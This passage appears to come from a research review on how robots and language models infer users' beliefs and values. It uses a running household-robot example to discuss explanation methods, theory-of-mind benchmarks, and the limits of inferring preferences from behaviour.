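When a neural network represents the reward, a feature's contribution can vary between situations, so one explanation no longer shows the whole reward. Mahmud and colleagues used 256 choices between explanations for neural networks, compared with 64 for linear rewards. In a coin-collecting game, this raised the average score from 0 to 29.1 out of a possible 29.3, though the worst result was 17.7. These experiments used computer-generated feedback, and few people would compare 256 pairs of explanations.

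### Testing for agreement

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, test only whether a robot's values agree with the user's, not whether the user understands the robot. They compare their method to a driving test that any robot can take. A robot passes if every plan that is best by its own reward is also best by the user's.

Mara's two trips would work as such a test. If she wants mud to count as much as three steps, she can ask whether the robot would take a two-step detour to avoid the mud, and whether it would cross the mud to avoid a four-step detour. A robot passes if it counts mud as between two and four steps, and it will then behave as she wants on these trips. The test doesn't require estimating what she believed about the robot beforehand, so Jonas could use it too if he shared her values.

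In a small grid with a goal, open ground and water, two questions were enough to verify the values of any robot that chooses rationally and uses the same features as the user. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues first had to infer the user's values from preferences. With simulated users, one six-question test was 100% accurate. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

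They also prove that two questions can be enough across infinitely many environments when rewards are not linear in known features. But the tester has to know the true reward, design both test environments and see everything the robot would do in each, and Mara can't do any of these.

| Method | What the user learns | Model of the user's beliefs | Rewards that are not linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual trajectories (Wehner and colleagues) | How the reward changes with the behaviour | None | Any that can score a course of action |
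| Explanation-guided alignment (Mahmud and colleagues) | Which features count in a given situation | None | Neural networks, with more feedback |
| Alignment verification (Brown and colleagues) | Whether the robot agrees with the user | None | Two questions in theory, under ideal conditions |

None of these methods uses a user model that would lead the robot to show Mara the detour and Jonas the crossing. They are most useful when users can recognise a wrong answer regardless of what they believed before.

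*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) presents a related measure for people who design reward functions. It scores how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. It needs only the rankings, so the reward function can take any form. With the score, participants picked the better reward function 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the reward functions, and their workload fell. But the score could show that a reward function was wrong without showing why, and a common theme in participants' comments was that the score alone was not enough.

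## Language models that infer the user's beliefs

The methods described so far estimate a user's beliefs from movements, test answers or a narrow range of replies, but users also express their beliefs when they talk. If Mara asks, "Why did you vacuum at one, when the nap is in the calendar?", she states her false belief, and a robot that understood the sentence would not need inverse planning to find it. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can interpret such sentences.

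*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 100 studies and divides methods for inferring mental states into two groups. Prompting methods ask a language model to infer a person's mental state directly. Model-based methods build an explicit model of the person's mind and use it to calculate their mental state. Hybrid methods use a language model to supply parts of that calculation.

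### Reading beliefs off a conversation

The direct way to infer a user's beliefs is to give a language model the conversation and ask it what the user believes. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes keeping the answers as explicit hypotheses that the system can revise. For example, a robot whose user is Mara might record both "Mara thinks the nap is in the calendar" and "Mara thinks I remember yesterday's nap", then drop one when she says more. It would use the same hypotheses to choose its plans and explanations.

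*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find out what students have misunderstood. One language model writes misconceptions the student might have. A search program keeps those closest in meaning to the conversation, and another language model ranks them. Unlike the educational games of Rafferty and colleagues, this method is not limited to a fixed list of misconceptions.

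Language models can confuse what a character knows with what is true. If a model is asked where Mara will look for the bottle that the robot moved, it may answer "in the dishwasher" because that is where the bottle is. Some earlier methods deleted the parts of the story that the character had not seen. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) keeps the whole story and has the model state what the character does and doesn't know before it answers. On false-belief questions from one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 41.1% to 86.0% and that of GPT-4o from 88.6% to 96.5%. Both models are several years old, and newer ones may not need this step.

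To choose an explanation, the robot also has to predict what Mara would do after hearing it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a language model's verbal prediction doesn't come with a belief state that one could change and then use to simulate behavior. Inverse planning represents the belief as an explicit variable, so the robot can test an explanation before giving it by replacing "on the shelf" with "in the dishwasher" in its copy of Mara's beliefs and calculating where she would then go.

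### A language model inside inverse planning

Inverse planning requires someone to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance, and they may leave out a relevant one. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes several hybrid methods that give part of this work to a language model, such as BIP-ALM (2024), in which the language model estimates likelihoods.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have the language model write the hypotheses too. Their method, LAIP, has four steps.

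1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the person wants and can give each a prior probability.
2. It receives a description of what the person can see and do, and estimates how likely each action would be if a given hypothesis were true. Each hypothesis gets its own request.
3. The person acts.
4. An ordinary program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the process returns to step 2.

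Their main test resembles the food-truck experiments. A diner can eat at a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. The diner starts in Room 1 and can see only the Chinese restaurant, which is open. The diner walks through Room 2 to Room 3, finds out whether the Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one.

The table works through a small version with three hypotheses and invented likelihoods. Each hypothesis starts at one third.

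| The diner... | Likelihood of going to Room 3 | Likelihood of turning back if the Japanese restaurant is closed | Posterior if closed | Likelihood of turning back if it is open | Posterior if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers Japanese food, then Chinese | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| prefers Chinese food | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

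Going to Room 3 is strong evidence against a preference for Chinese food, because the diner walks away from an open Chinese restaurant. The diner then turns back, and the best explanation for this path depends on what the diner saw in Room 3. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the diner most likely prefers Japanese food, since someone with that preference would turn back. If it was open, neither preference explains both moves, and random choice becomes the best explanation.

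In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses. Gelpí and colleagues gave each a prior of 5% and compared LAIP with other methods of drawing conclusions from the same hypotheses.

| Method | Restaurant closed: probability of "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" | Restaurant open: total probability of three hypotheses with weak or no preferences |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
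| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Direct question | 1.2% | 12.6% |

When asked directly, GPT-4o did worse than an even spread of probability, which would have given 5% and 15%. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for reasoning in repeated rounds, became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food. They gave too much weight to where the diner ended up and too little to the detour.

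Gelpí and colleagues then tested ten paths with seven language models. For all seven, LAIP's conclusions correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian calculation, and the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.94. The plain prompts produced no significant correlation for any model. Several smaller models did much better when an ordinary program applied Bayes' rule for them, while GPT-4o did about equally well either way.

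Another test used a benchmark of 300 scenes in which someone searches an apartment for an object. LAIP with GPT-4 inferred the goal correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Most of the gain came from scenes in which the person updated a belief during the search, where accuracy rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. When the person had a false belief, LAIP reached only 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 68.0% for BIP-ALM. This is a serious weakness for a robot that explains itself, because correcting false beliefs is a major purpose of its explanations.

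A final example shows why it helps to calculate likelihoods separately for each situation. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise birthday party and has seen Alice choose a meal four times. Three times, Alice ate something she didn't particularly like because of illness, her location or a lack of other options. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave 62.2% probability to hypotheses that Alice liked plain or comfort food. LAIP gave those meals little weight, since almost anyone would have eaten the same in her position. It gave 37.1% to two hypotheses that matched Alice's true preferences for Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7% when GPT-4o was asked directly. Alice was another language model with preferences set in advance, so here the researchers could check the answer, though only for one character.

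### Writing the whole model from a description

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use the language model for even more of the process. Their system, LIRAS, takes a written description of a situation and a series of pictures. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small Google model, writes code for the environment, including its objects and the effects of each action, and for the agent, including its possible goals and beliefs and what it can see. If the code doesn't run, Gemini writes another version. Gemini then converts the pictures into the terms of this code, and a separate program does the inverse planning.

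Ying and colleagues reused the food-truck scenarios and ratings of Baker and colleagues, so their results can be roughly compared with those of the earlier study's hand-built model. The table gives correlations with people's average judgments. The hand-built model's figures cover 73 scenarios, and the others cover all 78.

| Model | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built model (2017) | 0.78 | 0.91 |
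| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with its own code but no inverse planning | 0.03 | 0.19 |

LIRAS matched the hand-built model on beliefs but did worse on desires. The last row shows that Gemini's code helped Gemini little without the program that used the code for calculations.

LIRAS had a less consistent advantage over the reasoning model o3 elsewhere. In a set of maze games with keys and locked doors, o3 did slightly better than LIRAS in two versions (0.79 against 0.74, and 0.81 against 0.78). But with instructions that one key could open several doors, o3 dropped to 0.52 while LIRAS stayed at 0.75. All the language models tested here date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do as well without the extra program. As in the original experiments, the results were compared only with observers'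 conclusions.

In both hybrids, a language model writes the parts of inverse planning that took the most work by hand. In LAIP these are the hypotheses and likelihoods, and in LIRAS they are the models of the environment and the agent. Both methods still assume that people act sensibly given their beliefs. LIRAS uses the Boltzmann rule, so it could misinterpret a habit, such as Mara opening the nearer cupboard first. LAIP's likelihoods come from the language model, so they might reflect such habits, but they might also reflect stereotypes, as Gelpí and colleagues warn.

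A person or a model must still come up with the right hypothesis. LAIP writes its list at the start, so if the list leaves out sugar, observing more trips to the cupboard won't add it. LAIP also takes a lot of computation, because 20 hypotheses require 20 requests for every action. LIRAS needs rules that people take for granted to be stated explicitly, such as that nobody can walk through a building, and it works only on scenes laid out on a grid.

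*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method for a person and a robot building something together, each seeing the target from a different side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each target they might have in mind, then compares these predictions with what the person did.

### Answering questions about beliefs

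Most tests of theory of mind in language models ask about characters in stories, for instance where Bob will look for a ball that someone moved while he was away. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that a model can answer this without attributing any belief to Bob, by using the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that has language models write out the beliefs of characters in a story. It contains 895 short stories and 22,343 statements about what is true and what each character believes. A model first extracts such statements from a story. It then receives the reference statements and labels each one in seven ways, including whether it is true and who has access to the information.

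In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly says that Bob will look in the box, but gives the wrong answer about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think that Alice also believes the ball is in the box. A robot could make the same kind of error in its second-order estimate. For instance, it could correctly predict where Mara will look for the bottle but assume she knows that the robot moved it.

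Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at extracting beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the reference statements and adds few others. Labelling was easier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86.0% of the labels right. The models were only 56% to 75% accurate at identifying who had access to the information. Gemma 3 27B came second at extraction but last of nine models on ordinary questions about the same stories.

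The extraction scores are more useful for ranking models than as absolute measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements, although its lists had scored only 72.9 against human-written lists in a trial on 21 stories. GPT-5 judged which statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed less often with human judges, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models stayed much the same.

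### Using beliefs to help

Explaining itself is harder for a robot than answering such questions, because nobody asks it what Mara believes. It has to notice that her belief matters, work out what she believes and change its answer to fit. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) describes how tutoring depends on the same three steps. A tutor that misses a misconception won't address it, one that misdiagnoses it will choose the wrong approach, and a correct diagnosis doesn't help if the tutor just gives the answer away.

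*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use what they can infer about a user. Each of its 390 cases contains a request that rests on a false belief. In one example, a program stops because it can't find a software package, and the user asks the AI agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it would follow the instruction without fixing the error.

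Ruan and colleagues gave each model the same information and asked it either only to help the user or to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its solution. They repeated the second version with ten turns of earlier interaction. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models tested, marked the solutions against checklists. The table shows average solution scores out of 100 across software, culture, education and personal preferences.

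| Model | Asked to help | Told to infer and use the user's beliefs | The same, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Every model did better when told to consider the user's beliefs, so the models could infer more about the user than they used without that instruction. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26 when Ruan and colleagues told it to think step by step without mentioning beliefs. Seeing more of the interaction helped far more than being told to consider beliefs, which suggests that one message often contains too little evidence of what the user believes.

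Models also received either a description of the user's actual belief or one taken from a different case. The correct description generally improved their solutions, and the wrong one made them worse. A robot that misjudges Mara's beliefs could therefore help her less than one that doesn't guess at them.

In one case, a home cook tried to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, an open model, accepted the plan and suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together. This addressed the problem the cook described but not the actual mistake, which was putting the paste in the pot. GPT-5 told the cook that the paste needs a different preparation.

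Every case in the benchmark contains a false belief, so a model that always assumed the user was wrong would never lose points for it. But real users are often right. Ruan and colleagues had experts examine 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents, and 53 began with a complete and correct request. The agent recognised the problem and acted on it in only nine of the other 47. In 22 it followed the request literally, and in 16 it asked for clarification without questioning the user's mistaken assumptions. All 100 conversations had more than eight turns, which may make flawed requests look more common than they are.

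Training can make a model better at using a user's beliefs. After Ruan and colleagues rewarded the small model Qwen3-8B for inferring beliefs and solving the problem, its average solution score with ten earlier turns rose from 32 to 41. But language models wrote the users' messages in BASIS, and no real user read the solutions. The benchmark measures whether a model can produce an answer that fits a described belief. This is closer to tailoring an explanation than answering questions about Bob is, but it doesn't show whether the answer would change a user's mind.

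Better scores on story questions do not necessarily help users either. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in conversations, using four techniques that improve such scores. None significantly improved results in mathematics, coding or document editing with simulated users. In simulated counselling, some improved ratings for qualities such as empathy. They then asked 100 people to discuss a personal problem over three rounds and rank the replies from different versions of the models. The rankings showed no significant preference among the versions of either model (p = .52 for GPT-4o and p = .94 for Llama). The techniques' effects may be too weak for users to notice, and both models were old by 2026.

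### Personalised and generic explanations

The most direct comparison of explanations comes from teaching. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also saw a generic explanation. A third saw the same explanation and, after an error, two or three sentences about that error written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. For a fourth group, the same model acted as a Socratic tutor, asking questions until the participant found the answer or ran out of turns.

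Personalised explanations did not raise test scores significantly more than generic ones, and explanations in general did not reliably raise them more than seeing the correct answer did. The Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on problems like those they had practised (p = .048), but not on two other kinds of problem. The Socratic sessions averaged 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 in the other groups.

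Asher and colleagues suggest that the personalised sentences may have been redundant, or too much to read, because they were added to the generic explanation. Another possible reason is that Gemini explained each participant's error without first finding out the belief behind it. One participant in the Socratic group had to write an equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side, and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor could have explained that the equation lacked one x and the 10 feet for the gate, but instead asked two questions, after which the participant wrote, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". This showed that the participant thought the gate replaced the whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant then got the equation right.

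The tutor in this exchange improved its estimate of the participant's belief by asking. But the Socratic group also had more practice and almost twice as much time, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from better-fitted questions.

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) compared generic explanations of film recommendations with ones that a language model had adapted to the viewer, in an experiment with 759 people. The adapted explanations made people more likely to say they would watch the film, but this doesn't show that they understood the recommendation better. Users' confidence isn't a reliable measure of understanding either, because explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) raised confidence far more than accuracy.

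*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a framework for robots that gives a language model a record of what the user already knows, so that it can adjust the amount of detail in its explanations. The framework used this record effectively in tests, but the paper leaves the effect on users to future research.

Some researchers ask people what they believe instead of having a model infer it. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), participants rate misconceptions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then discusses the one they hold most strongly, using their stated reasons for believing it. A comparison group reads a textbook passage about their own strongest misconception. Only the first group has a conversation, and only that group gets arguments fitted to each person's reasons, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

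*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) uses comparison groups that come closer to isolating the effect of the user model. People teach a rule to a virtual agent that gives feedback while it learns. In one condition, the agent bases its feedback on an estimate of what the person believes. In the other two, the agent has no such estimate and gives extra feedback either when the first agent would have or at random.

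## Why behaviour does not settle what a person believes and values

A system can observe a user for months and still misjudge what the user believes. Suppose Mara starts the robot's vacuum cleaner at a quarter past twelve almost every day. A full clean takes an hour, so the noise runs into the baby's nap at one. She may care more about the floor than about the nap, or she may care more about the nap but keep expecting the job to take half an hour. Another month of the same behaviour would fit both possibilities equally well. If she misjudges the time, the robot should tell her, "A full clean takes an hour, so I would still be vacuuming at one," but she learns nothing from that sentence if she has already accepted the noise.

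### Values and mistakes can trade places

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which holds the person's values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's habits, biases and limits. The person's policy, π = p(R), is what they would do in every possible situation. An observer sees at most π and wants to know R.

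1. For any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from one to the other, if only a planner that ignores the rewards and always follows the policy.
2. Observation therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. A preference for simple hypotheses (Occam's razor) doesn't pick out the right pair, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
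4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.
5. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people value or how they plan, and cannot get them from observation alone.

The simplicity of something is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair has to produce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, and three absurd pairs are barely longer than it.

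| Planner | Values | What this would mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy regardless of the values | Everything is worth zero | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | All she wants is to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

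Someone who wants the baby asleep and plans fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants the baby awake and reliably works against their own wishes. The second description reverses both the goal and the planning, which takes only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity hardly favours the first. A robot that adopted the second description would try to wake the baby.

The claim that a reasonable pair is more complicated is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They note that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. But the shortest description of the behaviour could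 still use a complicated pair, because the behaviour is complicated too. The shortest way to write down a long table of planetary positions probably uses the laws of motion, even though those laws also cover planets that don't exist. This objection still doesn't rule out the double with the reversed values.

Observing the person's reasoning directly would help only a little. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning like a program could tell which she was pursuing only if they already knew what each part of the program stood for.

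### Assumptions about how people plan

In practice, people tell each other's mistakes and values apart, so they must share assumptions that a system could also use. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to separate the two with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude someone who works against their own wishes in every task, so they also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

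Knowing some of Mara's goals could help her robot work out what she believes. If it knows that she wants dinner on the table at seven, and dinner is always half an hour late, it can infer that she probably underestimates how long things take. It can then apply that inference to the vacuuming.

A neural network that learned how simulated people planned could infer their rewards better than a method that made a wrong assumption about their planning. But the network planned less exactly than a conventional program, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

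How accurate the assumptions must be depends on where they go wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, if they fall on exactly the actions that the system observed. They also find a condition that prevents this. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

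(2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person's real behaviour,

where c measures how strictly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves this limit. In their experiments, which included data from real players of Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a user model, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person's planning would leave only one possible reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that this assumption can fail because of an ordinary human trait. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, yet take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. When people discount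 the future in this way, their behaviour generally provides too little information about the reward to identify the best policy for them.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose the robot's quick clean works half the time, but Mara mistakes 40% of the bad results for good ones. She perceives a good result 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose quick clean really works 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only choices can never tell the two apart. A system can sometimes learn more by intervening.

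Confirmation bias is easier to detect than a fixed bias, such as overlooking a certain share of good results, because it grows with a person's confidence. If the observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while a person with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The same test can miss a fixed bias.

Most users would dislike a robot leaving crumbs on purpose. But unlike the observer in the proof, a robot that can inspect the floor knows how the options really turn out. It could show Mara that the quick clean left crumbs on five of the last ten days.

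### What people say about themselves

Mara could also say, "I thought it would take half an hour." Stuart Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that speech is behaviour too. Her sentence could also fit a suitably odd pair of planner and values, in which she says it to seem considerate.

In the post's optimistic case, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and an algorithm learns from them how to interpret everything else people have written about themselves. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. For instance, the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very similar to a taste. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Where the two differ, a bias is the more likely cause, because the person's preferences are the same in both.

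LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without language. LaCroix compares the problem to hiring an estate agent, who may want a quick sale while the owner wants a high price. LaCroix attributes such conflicts mainly to unequal information, and holds that only language can transfer information as complex as human values. Even if this is right, a listener still has to assume that the speaker is mostly sincere. That assumption doesn't come from observation, but it is very safe when the question is how long vacuuming takes.

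Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, measured how much a person's choice of words can add. Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" chooses a flight and also gives a reason. If that flight is the most expensive, the choice alone suggests that the person may like expensive flights, while the words point to the airline. The model assumes that people choose their words for two purposes:

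P(words | values) = α P(words that get the right flight now) + (1 − α) P(words that describe the values).

In a booking game, this model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as instructions. But the test used only the 91 games, out of 813, in which players had communicated best. The players also had an unusually easy task because the experimenters had told them what to prefer, whereas Mara has to work out her own preferences before she can describe them.

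### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Suppose Mara wants to bake a cake in the evening and reaches for the last eggs at lunchtime. If the robot assumes she plans the whole day, it will conclude she no longer wants the cake and say nothing. But if she just hasn't thought that far ahead, she needs to hear, "Those are the last eggs, and the cake needs three."

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends inverse planning to cover such mistakes. In its model, a person thinks a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, then plans again. The person can also do something unintended, or briefly confuse the goal with a similar one. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal while allowing for all three kinds of mistake.

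In the first of two experiments, an agent moved through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one scene, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without picking up the other keys, and got stuck. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The usual model, with the Boltzmann rule and complete planning, assigned more probability to the yellow gem, because that was the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

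In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spelled "paer", people concluded it was trying to spell "pear", while the usual model rated "reap" as more likely, which would take fewer moves to reach. The new model's inferences correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks.

Simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips. They also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, where the agent had to undo only one or two moves. Modelling limited planning helps most when a mistake is long or irreversible, like using up the last eggs.

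A robot that knows a person's goal still has to find out what went wrong before it can explain anything. A slip needs no explanation, but someone who hasn't thought ahead needs to hear about a later step. People also find this hard. Participants noticed mistakes 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

A related problem arises when the user is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if a person merely gets better over time, an observer can generally learn only which action the person likes best in each situation, not how they rank the others. The robot needs that ranking when Mara's first choice is impossible and it has to explain a compromise. The Boltzmann rule gives stronger guarantees, but the paper notes that a person would have to estimate the value of every option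 perfectly to follow it perfectly.

### When the user and the robot use different concepts

Mara may think of the dining corner as part of the kitchen, while on the robot's map the kitchen ends at the counter. When the robot says "The kitchen is clean", it is right according to its map, but Mara sees crumbs under the table and thinks the robot was careless or lied.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how such differences lead to wrong conclusions about values. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery in a courtyard. The only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food. An assistant that drew this conclusion might send her back to the restaurant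 and explain that it is her favourite, when she would rather hear that the building is open.

The researchers turned this into a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some with light blue notches that a person could walk through. Many people simplify such a scene by treating every block as solid. One simulated person preferred pink but ignored the notches, so this person could reach pink in only one of three grids and went to yellow in the other two.

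Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning concluded, with high confidence, that the person preferred yellow. A second model inferred the person's rewards R together with their simplified picture of the world, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

It correctly inferred that the person preferred pink. The method resembles the earlier work on people's false beliefs about what their actions do, but here the person's error comes from leaving out a distinction to save effort.

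Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% inferred the right preference in this difficult case, and at least 98% did in each of the other three. The joint model's conclusions correlated better with people's average answers (0.97 against 0.76), although each correlation was calculated from only four data points.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a robot could lose by ignoring the person's simplified picture. It is proportional to

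γ ÷ (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the weight on future rewards. This factor is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 90 at γ = 0.9, so a missed distinction can do far more damage when actions have lasting consequences.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a similar error, in which the robot is wrong about which options the person had. If Mara buys peanuts because the shop has run out of cashews, a robot that thinks cashews were available will overestimate how much she likes peanuts. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best available choice for the worst one and learns the opposite of what they want.

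Joint inference works when someone can list the distinctions a user might miss. Rane and colleagues specified the notches in their model in advance, and acknowledge that real settings have countless such features. In a flat, it may be easier for the robot to show Mara its map and ask her to draw the edge of the kitchen.

### Values that depend on circumstances or do not exist yet

The robot has so far represented Mara's values as fixed weights, such as 70% on quiet. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such a representation leaves out why people value things. People want many things only as means to others. Someone who gets a flu vaccination values it because it makes flu less likely. The paper proposes a formula for the total value of an outcome o:

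V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose a sleeping baby is worth 10 to Mara and a waking one 0. The baby sleeps through the nap with probability 0.9 if the flat is quiet and 0.2 if it isn't. If Mara doesn't care about quiet for its own sake, it is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to her when the baby is home and nothing when the baby is at its grandparents'.

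A robot that had learned only how much its user values quiet would keep sweeping with a brush in an otherwise empty flat, and could explain this only by saying that quiet matters to her. If it knew why she wanted quiet, it would vacuum and tell her, "The baby is out, so I used the fast setting."

This objection to weights is weaker than it may seem, because a designer could put the weight on the baby's sleep and let the planner work out that quiet helps. But on days when the baby is at home, Mara's behaviour doesn't show whether she wants quiet for herself or for the baby. To find out, the robot has to wait for a day when the baby is away, or ask her.

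De Font-Reaulx sees the structure of values mainly as a help in inferring them. Few people have ever shown by their actions that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone can infer this from their wish to stay healthy. In the same way, a robot could infer values it has never seen Mara act on.

Users may also have no preference to infer until someone helps them form one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker buying boots, who can't answer a question about tread depth without knowing what it does. They divide features into those a user can judge when asked, those a user has to see examples of, and those that need a technical explanation.

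They then asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences would last.

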